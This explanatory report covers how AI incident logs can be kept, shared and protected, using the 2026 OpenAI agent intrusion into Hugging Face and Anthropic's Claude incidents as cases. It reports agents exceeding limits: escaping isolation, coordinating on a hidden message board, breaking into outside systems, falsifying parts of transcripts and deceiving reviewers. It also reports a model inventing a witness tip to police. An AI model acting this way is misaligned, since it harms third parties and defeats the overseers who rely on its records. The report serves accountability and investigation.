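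An independent custodian, such as an audit firm, avoids that conflict but may have another, because its customer is usually the company whose records it holds. A custodian that keeps full logs can produce them even if the company refuses, but it also gives thieves one more place to steal them from. A custodian that keeps only tree heads learns almost nothing about users and can still show that a log was rewritten, but it cannot replace a log the company has deleted. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an operator that runs its own append-only log must still be trusted.

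Dividing control between two people helps only if one person cannot fill both roles. In NovaFabric releases before version 0.107, one person could both propose and approve a change to certain protected labels by supplying a second identity. The software now checks each identity against a list, so the protection depends on who controls the list.

A public body has the least commercial interest in the outcome and could compel companies to hand over evidence. But keeping everyone's logs there all the time would give the state a vast store of private conversations and business records. It could instead receive tree heads routinely and take custody of the full records only after serious harm, as the NTSB collects a recorder after a crash. It would also need rules for when a government agency ran the agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list custody across several organisations among the open problems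 of AI forensics, so the handover needs a procedure that records who copied which files, when, and with what hashes.

The three positions on record-keeping imply different standards of proof. Supporters of a mandatory recorder should not accept a company's signed log on its own, because they argue that evidence must not depend on the company's goodwill. They need a second record that the company did not write and, once harm has occurred, someone outside the company to hold the records.

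A developer could keep proof of a conversation without keeping the conversation itself, which supporters of rapid deletion can accept. It would give the user a copy of the chat and a random number, keep only a hash of the two together, and delete the rest. If the user later sued, anyone could check that copy against the hash. The hashes for 30 billion conversations would fill about one terabyte. However, the user would have to keep the exact text, and someone injured by another person's chat would have no copy to check. Those who want deletion also need to know that it happened, and they have to rely on inspections for this because no cryptographic method can prove that a company has kept no other copy.

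Those who favour company choice would accept a company's own log if it passes an independent test. The tester should choose which runs to check from a list the company did not write. The developer's billing records could provide that list, since even a developer that stores no prompts has to count the calls it charges for. If the developer billed for 312 model calls on the night of the deletion and the retailer's log shows 309, the tester can start by investigating the difference.

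## What records revealed in two investigations of 2026

The retailer's case is invented, but two investigations in 2026 tested real records in similar ways. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team each had part of the evidence. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and that one of them had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had investigated the models itself, using its own transcripts.

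### Two companies with part of the evidence each

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could attack software, and ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR, which examined the case with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

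| Who | Records it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own server logs, and some of the agents' logs from an outside machine | The identity of the model and its reasoning |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning text, the message board, security alerts, the model's weights | Hugging Face's server logs |
| METR and Redwood | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Direct access to OpenAI's systems, and use of the main model |

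Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Security staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and let it continue |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline and preserves its storage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
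| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before the intrusion. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Better logging would probably not have changed what they knew or understood. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

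Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack but could not tell who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considers two possibilities, a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving and an unrestricted model with downloadable weights, but neither was right. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

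The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left with an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had seen the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Because each company found these traces separately, the match is much stronger evidence than either company's account alone.

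### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary of how it reconstructed the attack. The agents had worked from a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine. Analysts matched the log entries to commands and to answers submitted in the evaluation, then compared them with logs from Hugging Face's own servers. They used AI models to decipher most of the encrypted material. The reconstructed sequence contains about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, and runs from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

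The figure of 17,600 counts only the actions Hugging Face recovered, so the true total may be higher. In its first disclosure, the company mentioned tens of thousands of automated actions but only a little over 17,000 recorded events. Some of the 17,600 actions also took place outside Hugging Face's systems. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals of 3,779 for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July. So about 28 per cent of the actions came before the compromise of the production systems, which OpenAI dates from 11 July.

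The reconstruction also depended on luck, because Hugging Face did not control how long the outside machine kept its logs and might have found nothing there a week later. Records from its own servers could have shown what happened to those servers, but they would have revealed much less about the preparation.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the developers' safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attack data, including stolen credentials, within the company.

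The refusals delayed the work but did not prevent it. Hugging Face does not say how much time was lost, but it says AI analysis took hours, when people would normally have needed days. A victim without the hardware or staff to run a large model would have been worse off. METR had the same problem inside OpenAI, whose filters interfered with the analysis until the company supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. An investigator therefore needs a suitable model ready before an incident, and a public investigator should not have to borrow one from the company it is investigating.

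The logs were also full of misleading material from the agents. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like real malware. Hugging Face could not reliably separate the events from the rest, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident, concludes that rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack path that an agent may have partly imagined. Rebuilding is a sound way to restore service, but it destroys evidence unless the company copies the affected machines first.

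### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them, including which models took part and how they reasoned. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The period excluded the first message boards, in May, and the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July.

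At first the three researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that favours agents that left obvious traces. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI used a simpler rule for the third visit and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. The two overlapping sets total about 1,300 transcripts. The larger set allowed at least one mistake to be corrected. METR had thought a recurring label referred to a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

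OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. METR pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, often because an agent's working environment had restarted, so METR estimates that the transcripts included slightly over 90 per cent of the activity.

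The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. To work out the order of events across a thousand agents, METR had to estimate when each action happened. It checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, at three quarters of a word per token. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One of these agents missed a large part of the data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously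 and deceptively. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it was misleading them, though they did not catch it lying.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text. METR, which took no payment, states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced its drafting and editing. That concern is reasonable, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have it.

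Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases.

The researchers also could not run the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, and the weights still exist. But it meant that researchers could not test explanations of the agents' behaviour by sampling the model repeatedly, for example by changing one message and seeing whether an agent still joined in.

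### What the evidence supports

The evidence is much stronger for what the agents did than for why they did it. Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's files both connect the agents to the intrusion, and the transcripts support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July. METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so there is little doubt that hundreds of agents cooperated.

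The published accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked. It notes that many agents had already concluded their tasks were impossible, and the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be attacked in the required way. An agent in that position would have little use for a legitimate solution. OpenAI describes a broader search for models, data and solutions.

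METR had better evidence of purpose than Hugging Face because it could read the agents' reasoning and messages, while Hugging Face had to infer purpose from actions. METR's conclusion is still uncertain, since it relies on summaries by AI analysts and on reasoning text that may not reflect the agents' actual reasoning. Different agents may also have had different aims.

Accounts of what the agents took have also changed. Lee wrote that, according to Hugging Face, nobody took user data, but this early assurance was too broad. Hugging Face later reported in a timeline that the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with security tests. OpenAI reports that an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to one of those tests, so it may be part of the same five datasets.

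METR lists several things it could not establish. Its copy of the message board did not cover other channels that some agents had used to communicate. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered old messages but could not rule it out. Tamper-evident storage might have removed that doubt. The agreed questions did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how it arose in training. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and its task did not include checking the report's claims.

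### How Anthropic searched its old transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

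A company can find such cases only by searching old transcripts, and a search can easily miss some, as Anthropic found earlier in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three more serious incidents, in which Claude had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts for an investigation by METR, Anthropic's staff noticed that the search had left some out. The omitted transcripts included a fourth break-in, from January.

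Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its September assessment of the four incidents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding four known cases is a weak test of a search. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each serious incident would still find all four one time in sixteen. Reasoning text can also mislead a reviewer that reads it. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, the monitor missed the worst one because the model's reasoning led it to classify the agent's environment as a simulation. A search that finds nothing else as serious as a break-in also does not rule out milder actions like those in the October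 report.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July, it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Its researchers later reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. It could correct the error because it still had the transcripts and working copies of the models.

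### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and remembered somebody "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

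Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The transcript and the prompt together show that the model made up evidence and that its instructions had a gap, which nobody could have identified from the submitted form alone.

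The tip never reached detectives because the site's filter marked it as spam, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", a criticism also reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The criticism was fair, because the message looked as if it came from a person and the police had little chance of tracing it to Anthropic without help. If it had got through the filter, detectives could have spent those two months on a witness who did not exist.

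### Speed, independence and retention

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion nine days after the compromise of the production systems began, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. Whether the victims noticed the harm explains much of the difference. Hugging Face was monitoring its systems, noticed the attack and published what it knew, while the police had no reason to look at a message in a spam folder. When a victim does not notice, discovery depends on how often the AI company searches its own records and what it searches for.

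Quick disclosure can also lack detail. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report in late July with the seven bullet points then available from OpenAI. A sensible company would publish the basic facts immediately, as both did, and label any explanation of the model's motives as provisional.

The OpenAI inquiry had more outside scrutiny than Anthropic's October review, in which Anthropic chose the cases, described them and judged their severity. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations to protect their systems and because they had asked it to. This is understandable, but outsiders cannot compare its account with the websites' logs. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police described it publicly. For its four earlier break-ins, Anthropic gave METR broader terms than OpenAI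 had, at least on paper. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Preparing the transcripts exposed the gap in Anthropic's first search before METR began its work.

METR could estimate how much of the activity it had seen because it had two records to compare, the messages and the transcripts. The October review covers many unrelated websites, and the second record is the logs held by each site's owner. Anthropic could ask some of the owners to check their logs for its test machines' addresses, which would give at least a rough idea of how many actions its search had missed.

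The Anthropic cases also show how long investigators may need transcripts. With thirty-day retention, the record of the false tip would have disappeared on 17 August, well before the two months were up. Even 180 days would have been too short for the January break-in, which Anthropic found in August, because a transcript from as late as 31 January would have expired on 30 July. Keeping these transcripts exposed no customer's conversations because they came from tests, but records of a break-in can contain data about the victim's users.

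## Whether records can be kept without exposing users

Most of the logs that investigators need come from real use and contain people's data. Engineers have proposed several ways to keep these records available to investigators but closed to almost everyone else.

### Removing names

A company can remove identifiers from a log before storing or sharing it, as OpenAI did with the 20 million conversations it produced in litigation. Software finds names, email addresses and phone numbers and replaces each with a placeholder. If the software always uses the same placeholder for the same person, an investigator can still follow CUSTOMER_17 from one query to the next. The retailer's investigator would lose little, because the blank order dates and the shortened table description explain what happened without anyone's name.

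Ordinary details can identify a person when combined. Many people are vets, many keep bees and thousands live in Shetland, but a conversation that mentions all three may be enough to identify one person.

Language models have made this kind of re-identification cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 Hacker News users whose profiles on the technology forum linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent identified 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 a profile. These users had not tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most.

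Several teams have tried to identify the people in 1,250 interviews about AI use, which Anthropic published after partly redacting them. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific scientific works, and Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33 scientists. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish their work. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent.

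Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm those matches, so Wen and Li also generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations each named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of them. Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had correctly identified the person.

| Treatment of the interview | Text changed | Average success of 12 model configurations |
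|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Cutting passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After ordinary masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of these interviews. False facts worked better, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False facts would be a poor choice for an incident log, because an investigator could waste days on a detail the software had invented. Everyone in the test had a public presence online, so the figures do not estimate the risk to an average user.

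Clues also accumulate across conversations. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) masked 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most 12 people and gave them together to an agent, which correctly named one member of the group. An agent also identified ten people from 40 of the search histories that AOL released in 2006. The researchers had chosen histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Both samples were selected because they seemed likely to reveal identities, so neither result gives a general rate. But the results show a drawback of consistent placeholders, which help someone trying to expose a user connect that person's conversations as much as they help an investigator.

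The company holding the log can also try to identify who wrote "anonymous" text by comparing it with conversations from named accounts. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real prompts by matching recent conversations to the most similar older ones. They set the matching threshold so that it wrongly matched at most 10 per cent of users with no earlier history. The method linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of about 30 users of coding agents, and for up to about 10 per cent of several hundred or more chatbot users. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their style made almost no difference.

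Masking is therefore more useful for disclosing a log than as the only protection for a stored one. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company needs to log from the part it needs to reveal. The retailer could keep the full contexts under tight control, give a regulator a masked copy and restore particular details on request.

### Studying patterns instead of people

Many safety questions concern patterns, and a company can study those without its staff reading conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

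1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model removes any description that still contains them.

An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in Clio's final descriptions. Clio assigned 94 per cent of 19,476 invented conversations to the right category, and processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

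With Clio, an investigator loses access to the individual case. The retailer's agent deleted the records in a single run, and step 3 would discard that run. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. For safety work, Anthropic leaves out steps 3 and 5, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Clio might show that agents at many companies were misreading blank fields, but someone would still have to read individual records to find out why, so those records would have to be kept.

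The privacy of the descriptions is also in dispute. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports an attack on a local copy of Clio containing invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and five symptoms, and could add conversations to the pool. With Claude models running the system, the attacker extracted the person's disease from 26 per cent of the targeted conversations in a pool of 1,000 and 2 per cent in a pool of 100,000. Every answer it gave in the larger pool was correct. These tests omitted step 5, which Annamalai and colleagues examined separately and found unreliable.

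In August 2026, Anthropic reported that three outside institutions had run studies through the system, now called Anthropic Insights. It had also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the testers failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study's design and plants conversations to exploit it. The risk to any one user looks small, but wider access gives more people a reason to attempt such an attack.

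### How long people take to notice harm

A company can delete most records after a short period but keep the relevant ones longer if it receives a complaint or a security alert. The longer people take to notice harm, the more likely it is that the records they need have already been deleted.

Suppose that people take 45 days on average to discover harm, and that unnoticed harm is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is. The delays then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of cases still undiscovered after *T* days is e^(−*T*/45). For retention periods of 30 and 180 days, that gives

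e^(−30/45) = 0.51 and e^(−180/45) = 0.02.

The shorter period loses about 51 per cent of cases and the longer one about 2 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the average delay.

| Retention period | Cases lost if discovery takes 10 days on average | 45 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5% | 51% | 78% |
| 90 days | Under 0.1% | 14% | 47% |
| 180 days | Under 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 365 days | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

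The time it takes to discover an incident varies widely. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, the false tip to Philadelphia police took two months to surface, and Anthropic found a January break-in only in August. Three cases are too few to establish a distribution, but they suggest that people notice some harms quickly while others stay hidden for a long time. If half of all cases take 5 days on average and half take 85, the overall average is still 45 days. Keeping records for 30 days then loses only 35 per cent of cases, but keeping them for 180 days loses 6 per cent, three times the earlier figure for that period.

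A company can easily underestimate the delay if it relies on its own cases. If the true average is 45 days and the company deletes logs after 30, it can investigate only the cases that came to light within 30 days. The average delay among those is about 13 days, so the company could wrongly conclude that keeping logs for 30 days is ample.

Attackers can also plant a compromise gradually. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even logs kept for six months may expire before anyone recognises such a compromise. For example, an attacker might get a false note into the memory of the retailer's agent on the first of each month from January to August. If the agent acts on the notes in late August and the retailer notices on 30 September, a 180-day retention period would mean that the logs showing how the first four notes got there are already gone. The retailer could avoid this by keeping a record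 of each note's origin for as long as the agent can read the note, and for the usual retention period after that. Records of permission changes need the same treatment. These entries are a tiny part of a log, so keeping them for years exposes users far less than keeping every conversation.

A trigger based on what the agent did can preserve records before anybody complains. Suppose the retailer keeps records of runs that delete data for a year and all other records for 30 days. If those runs are 1 per cent of the total but include 80 per cent of the harmful ones, the retailer stores about 11 per cent more data, and the share of cases for which it loses the records falls from 51 to about 10 per cent. Chatbots are harder to cover this way, because a conversation that slowly reinforces someone's delusion may contain no single event that could serve as a trigger.

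### Splitting the key

Encryption lets a company keep a record that it cannot read on its own. The retailer's software could encrypt each run with a separate key and split that key into five shares. Any three shares would be enough to rebuild the key, while two would reveal nothing about it. The retailer, the developer, an audit firm, a regulator and a consumer organisation could each hold one share.

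The cryptographer Adi Shamir published this method in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola and two do not. In a toy version, the key is 9, and after each calculation the software keeps only the remainder from dividing by 17. It picks two random numbers, here 4 and 3, and uses them to define a curve:

f(*x*) = 9 + 4*x* + 3*x*².

| Holder | f(*x*) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
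|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 48 | 14 |
| 4 | 73 | 5 |
| 5 | 104 | 2 |

The software then deletes the key and the curve. If holders 1, 2 and 3 agree to open the record, they calculate

3 × 16 − 3 × 12 + 14 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone learn nothing about the key, because for each of the 17 possible keys, exactly one curve passes through both their shares. A real key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values rather than 17.

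The arrangement protects users from a thief, a rogue employee or a subpoena that reaches only one or two holders. It also allows for some shares being lost. If each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its share, the chance that fewer than the three shares needed survive is about 0.9 per cent. However, the retailer's software handles the text before encrypting it, so a dishonest retailer could keep a readable copy.

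Split keys would slow an investigator down and also prevent searches across the records unless the key holders opened every record. Anthropic found old break-ins through such a search, scanning millions of transcripts for problems it had not noticed when they happened. The company could run automated checks before encryption, but only for dangers it had already thought of.

### Erasing data from a log that never changes

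A hash chain exposes any later change to a log, so deleting one customer's details seems bound to break it. The retailer can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a key for that customer alone, and computing the chain from the encrypted text. It keeps the keys in a separate database that it can edit. When a customer asks for erasure, the retailer takes these steps:

1. Check that no preservation duty or legal claim requires the data.
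2. Destroy the customer's key and every copy of it.
3. Add an entry to the log recording the date and the destruction, without naming the customer.

Once a customer's key is destroyed, nobody can read the details, but the encrypted text stays in place and the chain still passes every check. The method also works on backups and write-once storage, where ordinary deletion is slow or impossible. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 40,000 customers take up 1.3 megabytes. If the retailer has split a key among five holders, at least three must destroy their shares.

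The scaffold has to mark whose data each row contains as the row enters the context. If the model later writes "the beekeeper in Shetland has no last order" in its reasoning, software may not connect the phrase with a customer, and the phrase will then survive the erasure. The log also must not contain a plain hash of a phone number, since anyone can hash every possible number until one matches. The encrypted text is unreadable only while the encryption remains unbroken and no copy of the key survives, so the retailer should still delete the text when the retention period ends.

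An investigator keeps the time and type of each event but loses the erased customer's details. In the retailer's case, the other 39,999 records would normally be enough to explain the deletion. But if an instruction in a prankster's customer record caused it, the prankster could ask the retailer to erase the most important evidence. The check in step 1 would prevent this only if the retailer already suspected something.

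### Leaving the log with the user

A company can also give the user the only readable copy, either by saving the file on the user's device or by encrypting the company's copy with a key that only the user holds. A thief who breaks into the company then gets nothing readable, and a court has to ask the user for the conversation. The company can keep a hash to detect whether the user later edits the record.

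As with exported chats, this does little to help people harmed by somebody else's conversation or by an agent. The user may also lose the key or die without passing it on, and the company cannot search the conversations for a fault that affects many people.

### Processing that stores nothing

Some services are designed to leave no record. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers for requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. According to VentureBeat, these servers use personal data only to answer the request and never retain it. They also have no privileged interface for staff, even during incidents. Apple says it deliberately left out remote login and interactive debugging, in a passage quoted by the technology writer John Gruber (2024). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the system to Google's data centres under the same requirements, and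 says that outside researchers can verify the system's privacy commitments.

Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, also relies on sealed hardware. Pham and colleagues note that such systems work only with certain models or suppliers. A relay service that hides who sent a prompt is more flexible, but the developer can still read the text. In experiments, Pham and colleagues measured how often the developer could link that text to a known user.

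With sealed processing, thieves, courts and investigators cannot get past conversations from the server. An investigator has to rely on whatever the user's device saved. If the user kept the conversation and the company still runs the same model, an engineer can try repeated sampling. Otherwise, there may be nothing to examine. The loss is smaller with agents because, as with zero data retention, the retailer would still have its own logs.

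### What remains a choice of values

Some objections to keeping records now have good technical answers. A company can honour an erasure request without breaking a tamper-evident log, and it can preserve a conversation without letting its own staff read it at will. It can also keep risky runs for a year without keeping everything else that long.

Companies have to judge how many people's privacy to risk to solve one more case, because no technique can settle that question. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 100 harmful ones a year, and people take 45 days on average to notice the harm. Extending retention from 30 to 180 days would save the evidence in about 50 more cases a year, but it would also keep 150 million more conversations in storage at any time. Encryption makes each conversation safer but does not remove the risk, and people who consider any such archive an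 intrusion will still object to it if five organisations share the key. Sidhu and colleagues recommend both traceable logs and minimal personal data, and accept that each can limit the other.

Choosing how many shares are needed to open a record involves a similar choice. Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining each share, and each holder has the same chance of losing it. If any two of the five shares open the record, the thief succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and the record almost never becomes unreadable. If four are needed, the thief almost never succeeds, but investigators lose the record about 8 per cent of the time. Which is worse depends on what the log contains, and often it will contain both someone's medical history, which a thief would expose, and the only account of how somebody died, which investigators would lose.

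## Laws that require AI logs to be kept routinely

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to log what certain AI systems do and keep the logs for at least six months. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties don't apply yet because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026.

### What companies must keep

The record-keeping duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III to the Act lists its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit or identifying faces in a crowd. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. The duties fall on the deployer and on the "provider", the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A company that builds an agent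 for its own staff is therefore both provider and deployer.

Article 12 concerns design. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events have to help identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a police watchlist. The text published by the European Commission requires at least:

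- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

If police stopped a man because of a false match, this log would show which image produced the match and who confirmed it. It would not have to show which software version was running or how close the match was. If the system missed a wanted person, nothing on the list would require anyone to have kept the image.

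Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If a deployer's logs are stored by a software supplier that deletes them after thirty days, the deployer may therefore have broken no rule. The six-month minimum applies to the supplier only if it counts as the provider of the whole system.

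Providers must keep technical documentation much longer than logs. Article 18, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires them to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones. An investigator who starts in the third year can therefore find out how the provider designed the system, but probably not what it did during the incident.

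Providers must give authorities access to these logs if the authorities give reasons for the request, and deployers must cooperate with them under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The 2026 amendments gave stronger powers to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. With some exceptions, it now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the office enter such a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain any data needed to check compliance. The office can also impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but a company that keeps logs for only six months could have deleted the relevant ones four and a half years earlier. A retention order therefore helps only if the office suspects an infringement before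 the logs are deleted.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* gives the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

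- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement within two days, a death within ten days and any other incident within fifteen days. The deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and the provider may send an incomplete report first.

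The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. This resembles the aviation rule against disturbing wreckage, but it is weaker because the provider doesn't have to wait for the authorities' permission or save a copy of the system first. The restriction also applies only to the system's provider. If another company supplies the model, the article doesn't prohibit that company from updating it soon after the incident, and an investigator may then be unable to test the version that failed.

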